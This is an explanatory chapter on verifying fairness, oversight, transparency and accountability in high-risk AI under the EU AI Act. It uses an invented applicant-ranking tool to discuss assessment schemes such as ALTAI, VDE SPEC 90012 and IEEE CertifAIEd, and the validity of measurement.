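# Verifying the ethical properties of AI systems in regulated deployment

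## Ethical properties, verification and regulated deployment

An ethical property of an AI system is a feature, such as fairness, accountability, transparency or respect for people's autonomy, that the system must have in use to meet an ethical requirement. These properties matter most where AI helps determine something important for a person. Recruiters use it to sort CVs, lenders to score borrowers, schools to mark exams, and surgeons in robot-assisted operations. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the European Union's main law on AI, classes all four uses as high-risk. Under that law, companies that supply such systems will have to show that the systems meet requirements with ethical content.

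Checking that a hiring tool is fair is harder than checking a load limit, because people disagree about what "fair" means and have no agreed way to measure it. Inspecting the system may not help much either. The European Commission notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a rejected applicant was unfairly disadvantaged.

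The running example from here on is an invented system. A software company sells a large employer a tool that reads job applications, scores each one and gives the recruiter a ranked list. Under EU law, the software company is the provider, which supplies the system, and the employer is the deployer, which uses it.

### From principles to a checklist

Much of the vocabulary comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent committee that the European Commission set up in June 2018. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines are based on four principles, which *Towards a responsible innovation* lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention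 of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can get an explanation of how a system works and why it produced a result).

Nobody can inspect a principle directly, so the High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven more concrete requirements, with a trial list of questions. Companies tested the list in the second half of 2019, and fifty in-depth interviews informed the revision. The group published the revised list in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The table gives one ALTAI question for each requirement, reworded to fit the ranking tool.

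| Requirement | A question from ALTAI, applied to the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | What stops recruiters from relying too heavily on the ranking? |
| Technical robustness and safety | What happens when the tool has low confidence in a score? |
| Privacy and data governance | Does the tool use only the personal data it needs? |
| Transparency | Can the provider trace which data and which model produced a given score? |
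| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Did anyone ask the groups affected, such as older or disabled applicants, what fairness should mean here? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Could recruiters lose skills by leaving the sorting to the tool? |
| Accountability | Can an independent third party audit the tool? |

Many questions in the original ALTAI begin with "Did you". One is whether the provider put in place processes to test and monitor for bias. A provider can truthfully say yes and still sell a biased tool, because the answer shows that someone took a step but not what they found. The High-Level Expert Group on AI described ALTAI as a tool for self-assessment, and its members declined to guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. Organisations may also pick the questions that suit their sector. *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self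 Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (Inside Global Tech, 2020) noted that the list was voluntary and had no certification scheme. ALTAI is therefore much more useful for identifying questions than for answering them.

The group did consider one case where direct evidence is lacking: when there is no usable explanation of why a model produced a particular output from a particular input. In that case it accepts traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do instead, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. This is a concession, because traceability makes it possible to investigate a decision but does not explain to an applicant why the tool ranked her 212th.

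Academic research also has a gap. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) screened 235 papers that mention trustworthiness from the proceedings of two leading AI ethics conferences and kept the 43 that engage with it in substance. These papers focused more on technical attributes and much less on the people and institutions around a system. The review uses an existing distinction between the values that designers intend, the values that a design embodies and the values that people see realised in practice. These can differ. For example, the company behind the ranking tool may want fairness and may remove names and photographs from every application, but women may still rank lower because the tool marks down career breaks.

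### Verification and validation

In engineering, verification means confirming by objective evidence that a system meets a specified requirement, while validation means confirming that it serves its intended use under real conditions.

Human oversight is a good example. *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to deliver a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Suppose the provider of the ranking tool turns part of this into a specification that a recruiter can move any applicant up or down the list and that the tool logs the change. A tester can verify this in an afternoon by moving fifty applicants and checking that the log has fifty entries, and the result is hard to dispute.

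Validation takes longer. It tests whether recruiters with three hundred applications and a Friday deadline will overrule the ranking when it is wrong. An assessor might deliberately place several strong applicants near the bottom and count how many the recruiters move up. If the recruiters leave nearly all of them there, the oversight has failed validation even though the override passed verification. A system can also pass validation but fail verification, for example if recruiters correct the list sensibly but a software fault wipes the log.

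Article 14 refers to this problem by its usual name, automation bias, meaning the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But the specific duty is only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of that tendency, and a provider could argue that an on-screen warning is enough. The article's first paragraph, however, requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use, and a button that nobody presses is weak evidence that they can. It is unclear how much validation an authority will expect under the word "effectively".

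The same caution applies to performance metrics. In a note to ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI describes them as an abstraction of what a system actually does, and suggests also monitoring measures specific to the application. An accuracy figure from a test set can verify a specification about accuracy on that test set, but it provides little evidence of how accurate the system will be for next year's applicants.

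### Who does the checking

A provider can assess its own system. It has the training data, the code and the engineers who made the design choices, so it can run tests that no one else can, but its sales also depend on the result.

A customer can assess a system before buying it or while using it. The employer in the example can see how the tool behaves with its own applicants and recruiters, which the provider may never see, and can decide not to buy it. The employer usually lacks access to the training data and a specialist's time. The High-Level Expert Group on AI intended ALTAI for systems that an organisation procures as well as those it develops, and suggested that procurement officers and front-line staff help to fill it in.

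An independent body has no stake in the sale, although the provider commonly pays its fee. However, it depends on what the provider chooses or is required to hand over. An outside auditor who receives only a slide deck and a summary of test results may well know less than the customer. A reader of any assessment should therefore ask both whether the assessor was independent and what information it had access to.

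### What regulation adds

In regulated deployment, somebody outside the company can demand proof, refuse permission or impose a penalty, whereas a company that fills in ALTAI can ignore a result it dislikes.

The AI Act is one example of a law that lets regulators demand proof. Providers must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance clearly enough for an authority to assess it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets national bodies that enforce non-discrimination and other fundamental rights obtain these documents through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on the market. The amendment also sets out the powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems itself. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff, order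 a company to give them access to a system, and have a system withdrawn from the market. If a company does not comply, they can impose a periodic penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day.

The AI Office has sole competence over the ranking tool's provider if the same company or corporate group also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model, or if the tool forms part of a very large online platform. If the provider licensed another company's model and the tool is not part of such a platform, a national authority is in charge. The employer normally answers to a national authority in either case.

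Agent Liability EU, in *EU AI Act Article 99 penalties fines deployer guide*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches, and at €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The higher figure of each pair applies, except that smaller companies face the lower one.

Refusing permission in advance is less common. In aviation, the regulator approves a design before it enters service, but no authority licenses an applicant-ranking tool before it goes on sale. Any official check of the tool happens after that, and there may be none.

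This affects what counts as good evidence. A colleague who doubts a test result can ask the person who ran the test. An inspector may not be able to, because the AI Office can impose penalties up to five years after an infringement, and by then that person may have left. The inspector would then have little besides the records.

### The AI Act's high-risk regime

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a handful of practices, leaves most AI systems alone and places its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists these uses, in areas that include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex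 I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product requires assessment by a third party.

A provider can argue that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. This exemption is not available for the ranking tool, because scoring people on their work history is profiling. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High-risk AI systems* that a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk.

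Several duties have clear ethical content. Data governance requires providers to train and test their systems on data that meets quality criteria, and to look for biases in it and correct them. For this purpose, the European Union allows them to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, but only if other data, including synthetic data, is inadequate, and they must delete it afterwards. Transparency requires that deployers get instructions that let them understand what the system does and where it fails. Article 14 requires human oversight. For record-keeping, the system must log events automatically as it runs. Risk management covers all of these duties, and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes it in *High-risk AI systems* as a continuous process over the system's whole life.

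The binding requirements for high-risk systems match the 2019 guidelines closely but not completely. They don't include environmental well-being, for example. Some duties also apply only to certain users. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, notes that public authorities must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, as must those who use one to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. A private employer that uses one to rank applicants would ordinarily not have this duty, which seems odd given what is at stake for the applicants.

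Providers show compliance through conformity assessment, and for most uses in Annex III they carry it out alone. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for every listed area except biometrics. This procedure does not involve a notified body, the Act's term for an independent assessor designated by a member state. The company that sells the ranking tool will therefore assess the tool itself. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that biometric systems may take the same route if the provider has applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. It adds that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change beforehand. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, and adding AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

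As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies. The European Union postponed them in the 2026 amendment, which Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The amendment is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Providers and deployers of Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months longer than before. The deadline for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

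A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. The ranking tool's provider could therefore sell an unchanged version to private employers well into the 2030s with no conformity assessment under the Act. Software rarely stays unchanged for that long, so a lot will depend on what the authorities treat as a significant change.

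The official reason for the delay is largely that the supporting standards are late. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. EN 18286, on quality management, came out in October 2026, but the rest, including one on bias, are still in development.

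Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. One can accept the point about time without sharing that objection, because a later deadline leaves providers no clearer about which test of fairness will satisfy an inspector.

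For now, providers and auditors have to choose their own evidence and be ready to defend the choice. Measurement quantifies some aspect of the system's behaviour, such as the shares of male and female applicants that the ranking tool places in its top fifty. In expert observation, qualified people watch recruiters use the tool, at work or in a simulation, and make a structured judgement. A process audit examines whether the company followed set procedures when building and running the tool. Documentary evidence consists of the technical files, logs, impact assessments and other records that the company can produce to support a claim.

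## Breaking an ethical requirement into claims that can be checked

Suppose the contract between the employer and the provider states that the ranking tool "shall be fair". An assessor cannot test that requirement because it doesn't specify whom it protects, in which jobs, or compared with whom. The assessor therefore replaces it with claims, which are statements about one system in one context of use that evidence can support or refute. Much of the ethical disagreement comes up at this stage, before anyone has collected data.

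### Fixing the system, the users and the context

The assessor starts by writing down what the claims will be about, in this case version 3.2 of the tool, with this employer's settings, ranking applicants for junior accounting posts. A typical vacancy attracts three hundred applications. Twelve recruiters work from the ranked list and interview about twenty people for each post, nearly all from the top fifty. Because this is a high-risk use under the AI Act, the evidence may eventually have to satisfy an authority as well as the employer.

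Which evidence is relevant depends on these details. Another employer could buy the same version and set it to automatically reject everyone below fiftieth place. The assessor's evidence about how recruiters correct the list would then be useless, because no recruiter would open the rejected applications.

The applicants never use the tool, but they have more at stake than the recruiters who do. Some of the people affected are harder to find. An accountant who hears that the tool marks applicants down for career breaks may not apply, so she won't appear in its logs.

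### Four claims about the ranking tool

From the requirements on non-discrimination, human oversight, transparency and accountability, the assessor derives four claims:

- The ranking does not unjustifiably disadvantage women.
- Recruiters can overrule the ranking, and they do.
- Rejected applicants can learn why they were unsuccessful and contest the result.
- A named person answers for errors.

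A full assessment would need more claims, for instance on age and disability, but even these four need careful wording. The word "unjustifiably" is needed because the tool may rank a woman lower for lacking an accounting qualification, which few people would object to. If it ranks her lower for spending two years caring for a child, the provider would have to show that unbroken experience matters for the job.

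The claim about women also concerns rank, not who is eventually hired. *Implementing AI ethics* (Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, 2025) describes an applicant whom a system filters out because of gender after the applicant has lost interest in the job. The decision is biased even though it makes no difference to that applicant, so a claim about lost jobs would not cover this case.

"Contest" means that someone with the power to change the result reviews the application again, so a letter of explanation would meet only half of that claim. A named person is required because of a common dispute in which the provider blames the employer's settings and the employer blames the provider's model.

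### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

*From Principles to Practice* (2020) presents one method, the VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators, observables), for connecting ethical values to things that can be measured or graded. The report comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group, an interdisciplinary group led by VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. A value is a general ethical concern, such as justice. A criterion defines when the value is fulfilled or violated. People usually cannot observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they rely on indicators, which are signs that it does or does not. Observables are the measured quantities or graded answers that show how far an indicator holds.

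For the claim about women, the value is justice. The criterion might be that qualified women and men have the same chance of reaching the top fifty. The indicator is the gap between the two groups' success rates, and the observable is that gap in percentage points, measured over a set of vacancies.

The AI Ethics Impact Group says that no level follows logically from the one above. People have to argue for each choice, and each involves a value judgement. In the group's example of a lake, residents who drink the water want little phosphate in it, while people who fish there want more, because it feeds the food chain. Both sides can accept the same laboratory reading and still disagree about whether the water is good.

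The ranking tool has the same problem. Suppose women make up 120 of the 300 applicants and 30 of the 100 who are qualified for the post. The tool's top fifty contains 15 women, or 30%. This matches their share of the qualified applicants, but their 40% share of all applicants would give 20. The assessor has to choose which comparison to use, and that choice also depends on who decided which applicants were qualified.

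The group published sample tables for transparency, justice and accountability, but warned that they were not detailed enough to use directly. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) developed the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, which VDE now presents as one of four building blocks for demonstrating trust in AI. The specification covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each indicator is a question, and the observables are answers graded from A, the best, to G. Some indicators are "negative anchors", where a G gives the whole criterion a G.

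One question is how easily people can reach the system's channel for feedback and information. A system earns an A if everyone with a justified interest can contact the channel and gets a direct reply, and a B if only users can contact it. In the example, the users are the recruiters, so the tool could earn a B even though rejected applicants cannot use the channel, and an assessor who reads only the grades would not notice.

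### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

VDE SPEC 90012 sets no minimum grade. Hauschke and Hildebrandt leave that to companies, users and public bodies, so someone has to decide which results would refute a claim, ideally before seeing the data. An assessor who already knows that the gap is six points, and whose client is paying the fee, may well settle on a limit of seven, which lets the system pass.

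The table shows one possible plan for the ranking tool. Its thresholds are invented, and a real assessor would have to justify each one.

| Claim | What the assessor examines | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking does not unjustifiably disadvantage women | Success rates of qualified women and men over twenty vacancies, with a panel that has not seen the ranking deciding who is qualified | Women's rate is more than five points lower, and the provider cannot show a job-related reason |
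| Recruiters can overrule the ranking, and they do | Forty strong applications placed near the bottom of real lists | The override fails, or recruiters move up fewer than half of them |
| Rejected applicants can learn why and contest the result | Replies to thirty requests, and the reviews that follow | A reply gives no reason specific to the applicant, or the reviewer cannot change the result |
| A named person answers for errors | The contract, and an interview with the person it names | Nobody accepts the role, or the person named has no power to suspend the tool |

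Whether a gap could be due to chance depends partly on the number of vacancies. With 30 qualified women and 70 qualified men competing for a single post, a ten-point gap would often arise by chance. Over twenty such vacancies, a gap of more than five points against women rarely would. The plan should therefore also state when there is too little evidence to decide.

Safety engineers also find failure conditions by starting with the harm and working backwards. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) adapt a hazard analysis method used for safety-critical systems. They list losses that stakeholders would find unacceptable, then the hazards that could lead to each loss, the actions that create the hazards and the scenarios that might cause those actions. They use these to derive constraints, design recommendations and finally requirements, each with a verification method.

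One of their chains starts from the loss of the ability to explain a decision. One hazard is that the system gives a wrong explanation, and the causes they consider include an unsuitable explanation method, wrong parameters and inappropriate data. One resulting requirement is that the system displays explanations, which a demonstration can verify. Another is that it displays how faithful those explanations are, meaning how well they reflect what drove the output, which requires an algorithmic test. The test is needed as well as the demonstration, because a tool that gives every rejected applicant a plausible but false reason would pass the demonstration.

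Zhou and Chen apply their platform to a system that shortlists job applicants and describe the workflow, but they report no findings about the system. The case shows that an assessor can organise an assessment this way, but not that the method catches more problems than a checklist does.

### IEEE CertifAIEd

In its CertifAIEd programme, IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, identifies the factors that promote a quality, called drivers, and those that undermine it, called inhibitors. For accountability, IEEE convened volunteers, including lawyers, auditors and computer scientists, who settled on five drivers over sixteen workshops: organisational governance, clarity of operations, human oversight, user interactions and the upkeep of an ethical profile. The three inhibitors are errors, inadequate records and "rubber stamping", which means doing the minimum needed to look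 compliant.

Each factor has a requirement, a list of the parties who must meet it, the evidence they must supply and a score from 1 to 5. The usual pass mark is 3. For human oversight, the evidence includes a protocol for human intervention and management's approval of the intended use. The amount of human review depends on the application. A chip in a fire alarm needs review only at design and manufacture, but decision-making in human resources, which IEEE names explicitly, needs it throughout the life cycle.

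The inhibitors are the most useful part of the scheme, because they prompt an assessor to look for motives. IEEE's specification for transparency lists concern with liability and the protection of trade secrets among the inhibitors. Both could affect the claim about rejected applicants, since the employer may fear that a frank explanation will end up in court, and the provider may refuse to reveal how the tool weighs a career break.

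The evidence against rubber stamping is less convincing. It includes organisation charts, annual reports, board minutes and a register of ethical issues, all of which a company that cared only about appearances could produce. Questionnaires completed by business partners and interested third parties are better, provided the company does not choose who receives them.

The claim about women belongs under IEEE's (2022) separate specification on algorithmic bias. According to ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications*, the product certification assesses whether an organisation's AI tool conforms to the whole framework.

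### What the schemes leave to judgement

VDE SPEC 90012 describes the answer that earns each grade, so two assessors with the same documents should often agree on the grade. They may still disagree about whether a C is good enough for hiring. CertifAIEd has a default pass mark, but its published criteria do not describe what separates a 3 ("meets baseline requirements") from a 2 ("needs improvement"). Phrases such as "reasonable and proportionate" leave much to the judgment of the assessor, who may also change the scale to suit the evidence. The published specifications for accountability and transparency cover only the top level of criteria, and the more detailed levels may leave less to judgment.

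Neither scheme defines fairness for the ranking tool. Under VDE SPEC 90012, the provider commits to a definition and then adopts metrics that match it. The best grade for metrics, an A, depends on how the provider developed, documented and published them. As with ALTAI's "Did you" questions, the results don't count, so a provider could still get an A if its figures showed that qualified women do much worse than qualified men.

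The scheme has a similar gap on oversight. An A on protecting the operator's decision-making requires a record of both the system's proposal and the human decision. An assessor could use those records to count how often recruiters depart from the ranking, but the grade does not depend on the count. For both claims, the assessor has to add an outcome test because the scheme does not include one.

### Who should choose the criteria

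If every level involves a value judgement, it matters who makes it. Of the seventeen experts in the project group listed in VDE SPEC 90012, nine worked for BASF, Siemens or SAP, and most of the others came from universities and research or testing organisations. The list includes no trade union or anti-discrimination body, and VDE's procedure does not require all potential stakeholders to take part.

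To get an A under the specification, providers must involve marginalised groups in development, and work with those groups and the system's target groups on how to define fairness, which metrics to use and how to handle trade-offs with other aims. The AI Ethics Impact Group likewise gives its top rating for participation to providers that include affected people regularly, and a lower rating to those that do so only once.

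For the ranking tool, the assessor could recruit a paid panel of past applicants, including unsuccessful ones, along with people from a trade union and a disability organisation. The assessor should show the panel two applications that differ only in a career break and ask whether the tool may rank them differently, and why. Abstract questions about justice would probably produce little. The panel should meet before the criteria are final and again after the assessor has turned them into indicators, because a technical choice, such as the definition of "qualified", can undo an ethical one.

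The provider and the employer should not choose the test alone, because both benefit if it is easy to pass. A small panel should also have a say, but it may not represent thousands of applicants, its members may disagree, and the treatment they prefer may be unlawful. Participation also costs money, and a provider can use it just for appearances. These are reasons to record who took part, what they disagreed about and which of their proposals the provider rejected.

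The schemes are less clear about who decides when values conflict. The AI Ethics Impact Group would have regulators rank the values for each type of application, for example by negotiating with everyone affected. But it also lets users settle conflicts by their own preferences. In hiring, that could let an employer put speed ahead of an applicant's chance to contest a rejection.

### How this step goes wrong

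Assessors are often tempted to choose criteria for which data already exist. The ranking tool logs each applicant's position, so anyone can count the women in the top fifty. If the employer has no record of applicants' disabilities, nobody can produce the same count for disabled people, and assessors may drop the question without saying so. The AI Ethics Impact Group accepts that the choice of indicators depends partly on available data. Where data are missing, an assessor can at least report the claim as untested.

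VDE SPEC 90012 sets numerical thresholds unevenly. It has them for the renewable energy that supplies the developer's data centres, starting at 99% for the top grades, but not for the gap between women and men. It also counts ecological sustainability as part of fairness, so the source of a data centre's electricity can affect a hiring tool's fairness grade. This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure.

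Other claims are too vague to disprove. For example, almost any step would satisfy the claim that "the provider takes appropriate steps to reduce bias". The assessor can ask the provider which result would make it withdraw the claim. If the provider cannot name one, the assessor should rewrite or drop the claim.

Part of a claim can also go unchecked when specialists divide the work. *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper by Cremers, Englander and colleagues for a planned German certification scheme, defines six audit areas so that individual specialists can evaluate each one as far as possible. That is practical, but the claim about rejected applicants involves both a technical explanation and a working appeal. A transparency specialist might approve the explanation while nobody checks whether an appeal has ever succeeded.

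Finally, an assessor may leave out the context. The AI Ethics Impact Group does this deliberately in its proposed ethics label, which rates a system independently of its use, as an energy label rates a fridge. A separate matrix classifies the use by the intensity of possible harm and by how much the affected people depend on the decision. Leaving the use out of the rating makes products easier to compare, but the rating is then of limited help for deciding about a particular use. Martin and colleagues applied a modified VCIO model to a robot that investigates radiological hazards and to a face-swapping system, and they argue that indicators need adapting to each case. IEEE allows for this by tailoring its general criteria to a sector or culture, which it calls "profiling".

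If the employer starts using the ranking tool for warehouse jobs, where many applicants write in a second language, the version number and the label could stay the same. The assessor would still need a new panel, a new definition of "qualified" and probably a fifth claim, about language.

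## Which attributes can be measured and which cannot

The assessor needs evidence for each claim about the ranking tool, and a number is often the most attractive kind because other people can check it. Robustness, leaks of personal data, electricity use and differences between groups can be measured fairly well once someone has decided exactly what to measure. For accountability, autonomy and dignity, the assessor can count related things, but those counts do not measure the property itself.

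### What counts as measurement

On the strictest view, measuring something means comparing a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind, as a balance compares a parcel with a standard kilogram. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) conclude that nobody can measure trustworthiness in this sense, since it has no standard unit. They add that assessors can still place each attribute of trustworthiness on a scale of some kind. For accuracy, they can base the scale on counts of right and wrong answers. Usability and interpretability depend on human judgement, so assessing them also requires a rigorous way of handling subjective opinions.

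The official definition is a little broader. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, an entry in the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's vocabulary of measurement, covers any process of experimentally obtaining values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. Counting and calculating from a model both qualify, so counting the women in the tool's top fifty is a measurement. An assessor can classify properties that have no magnitude, such as the reasons for rejecting applicants, but cannot measure them.

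This boundary may move. JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), a draft of the next edition, also covers examining properties that have no magnitude, because its drafters think transparent processes and reliable results matter more to the field than quantities do. The new edition went to ballot in April 2026, and the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* lists it as unpublished.

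JCGM sets three conditions for any measurement: a description of the quantity that suits the intended use, a procedure and a calibrated measuring system. These conditions matter more to an assessor than the label "measurement". "The fairness of the tool" meets none of them. "The gap in success rates between qualified women and men over twenty vacancies" comes much closer. The assessor can also calibrate the panel that decides who is qualified, by giving its members the same practice applications and discussing where their decisions differ.

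### Scales and the arithmetic they allow

The usual classification, which goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, has four types of scale. Each allows everything that the scales above it in the table allow, and something more.

| Scale | Example from the ranking tool | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: categories with no order | The main reason for a low score | Counting cases and finding the most common category |
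| Ordinal: an order, but unknown distances | A grade from A to G under VDE SPEC 90012 | Ranking, and finding the middle grade |
| Interval: equal steps, but no true zero | The date on which the employer answers an appeal | Differences and averages |
| Ratio: equal steps and a true zero | The number of days an applicant waits for an answer | Ratios, such as "twice as long" |

If the tool scores applicants from 0 to 100, an applicant with 80 is not necessarily twice as suitable as one with 40, and the step from 40 to 50 may reflect a smaller difference in suitability than the step from 80 to 90. Unless the provider can show that equal steps in the score reflect equal differences in suitability, the assessor should treat the score as ordinal, meaning that it only ranks applicants, and avoid comparing the average scores of women and men.

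Averaging ordinal grades is a common mistake. *EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026) does this in its framework for rating the ethics of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Accountability, for example, has four criteria: logging actions, making decisions auditable, acknowledging errors and making clear who did what. A rater gives each criterion a 0 (absent or contradicted), a 1 (partial or inconsistent) or a 2 (clear and consistent). The formula divides the sum of the ratings by the highest possible total and multiplies by ten.

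If agent A gets a 1 on all four criteria, and agent B gets a 2 on the first two and a 0 on the others, both score 5.0 out of 10. But the numbers 0, 1 and 2 only record an order, so 0, 1 and 3 would do just as well. With those numbers, A scores 3.3 and B still scores 5.0. With 0, 2 and 3, A scores 6.7 and B scores 5.0. Which agent ranks as more accountable therefore depends on the choice of numbers.

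Another problem is that the overall score is a weighted average in which accountability counts for 15%, so an agent with no accountability could still get 8.5 out of 10. The negative anchors in VDE SPEC 90012 limit this kind of compensation. Pallikala and Hariprasad want raters to report the evidence along with the scores. They have not yet applied the framework to real agents, so they could still drop the average and publish the separate ratings. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which proposes several measures of how AI systems exercise agency, likewise advises against reducing them to a single task score.

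Mattioli and colleagues combine attributes more cautiously. They would first convert each one to a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully satisfied) that represents the stakeholders' preferences. Because the usual weighted sum assumes that the attributes do not interact, they suggest a formula called the Choquet integral, which allows for interactions. In 2023 they were still working on this step. The combined score could help an employer choose between two tools, but it would reflect how satisfied certain people are with a mix of attributes, so recruiters and rejected applicants would probably arrive at different scores for the same tool.

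### Reliability and construct validity

A measurement can use the right scale and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use methods from the social sciences to detect this. A "construct", in their terms, is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, and each inference involves assumptions. If they use income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, they will underestimate the status of a wealthy artist with a small income.

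A reliable measure gives similar results for similar inputs. Jacobs and Wallach describe a model that inferred teachers' effectiveness from pupils' test scores. It gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely improves that much in a year, so the measure was probably at fault. An assessor can test the ranking tool in a similar way by submitting the same three hundred applications twice, in a different order the second time.

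When people assign the grades, different raters should also agree. This matters a lot for ethical properties because much of the evidence comes from human judgement, although Jacobs and Wallach leave it out as less relevant to quantitative methods. Pallikala and Hariprasad plan to have two trained raters work independently, with a target Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two raters agree on 85% of their ratings and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.70.

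Two raters can agree perfectly and both be wrong, so an assessor must also consider construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects:

- Face validity: the results look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. A risk score that counts arrests as crimes falls short, because police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones.
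- Convergent validity: the measure agrees with other sound measures of the same construct. Agreement with another score based on arrests would prove little.
- Discriminant validity: the measure does not pick up some other construct by accident.
- Predictive validity: the measure predicts relevant facts that did not go into it.
- Hypothesis validity: the results support what researchers have good reason to expect about the construct.
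- Consequential validity: the effects of using the measure are acceptable.

Some American health care programmes offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and many of the models that select these patients use the cost of care as a proxy for need. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. A test of how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed this disparity.

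The ranking tool could have the same fault. Suppose the provider trained it to predict whom recruiters had hired. It might do that accurately and still be poor at finding good accountants. The assessor can compare the scores with the later performance of the people hired, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation. The same concern applies to AI models used as graders, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines using Jacobs and Wallach's framework.

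### Five questions for sorting attributes

An assessor can use five questions to decide whether to rely on a measurement:

- Can the people involved agree on a definition, at least for this use?
- Does the attribute produce an outcome that someone can observe?
- Will the context stay stable enough for the result to remain true?
- Can someone defend the threshold between passing and failing?
- Would the measure still work if the provider set out to score well on it?

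The third question is easy to overlook. In *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues argue that nobody can assess these attributes unless the system's operating conditions are clear, and that many AI prototypes leave them vague. The fifth question reflects Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target.

An attribute without an agreed definition may still be measurable if the people involved choose one. If the attribute has no observable outcome, more data will not help, and the assessor needs another kind of evidence. Awadid and colleagues allow for this by letting a basic attribute have either a metric or an "expected proof".

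The table applies the questions to the ranking tool. The verdicts are judgements, and another assessor might dispute some of them.

| Attribute | What an assessor can measure | What remains difficult | Fitting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The gap in success rates between groups | Definition and threshold: people disagree about which gaps matter | Measurement, after affected people have helped to choose the definition |
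| Privacy | How often an attacker can recover personal data | Definition: a tool that leaks nothing may still use data it should not have | Measurement, with documents on what data the provider collects and why |
| Robustness | How much scores change when someone rewords an application | Context: next year's applications may look different | Measurement, repeated after changes |
| Transparency | The share of required facts that the provider discloses | Target: a provider can disclose everything in a form that nobody understands | Documents, with a check that readers understand them |
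| Explainability | How closely an explanation matches what drove the score | Definition: an engineer and an applicant need different explanations | Measurement, with observation of people using the explanations |
| Human oversight | The share of planted errors that recruiters correct | Context and target: recruiters may behave differently under pressure or when watched | Expert observation, with counts |
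| Autonomy | How often applicants ask for a person to read their application, and get one | Outcome: an available choice may not feel like a free one | Interviews and expert observation |
| Dignity | Complaints about degrading treatment | Definition, outcome and threshold | Interviews with applicants and structured expert judgement |
| Accountability | The share of decisions with complete records | Outcome: records do not show whether anyone will answer for an error | Process audit, contracts and interviews |
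| Contestability | How long appeals take and how many succeed | Threshold: there is no correct share of successful appeals | Process audit, with test appeals |
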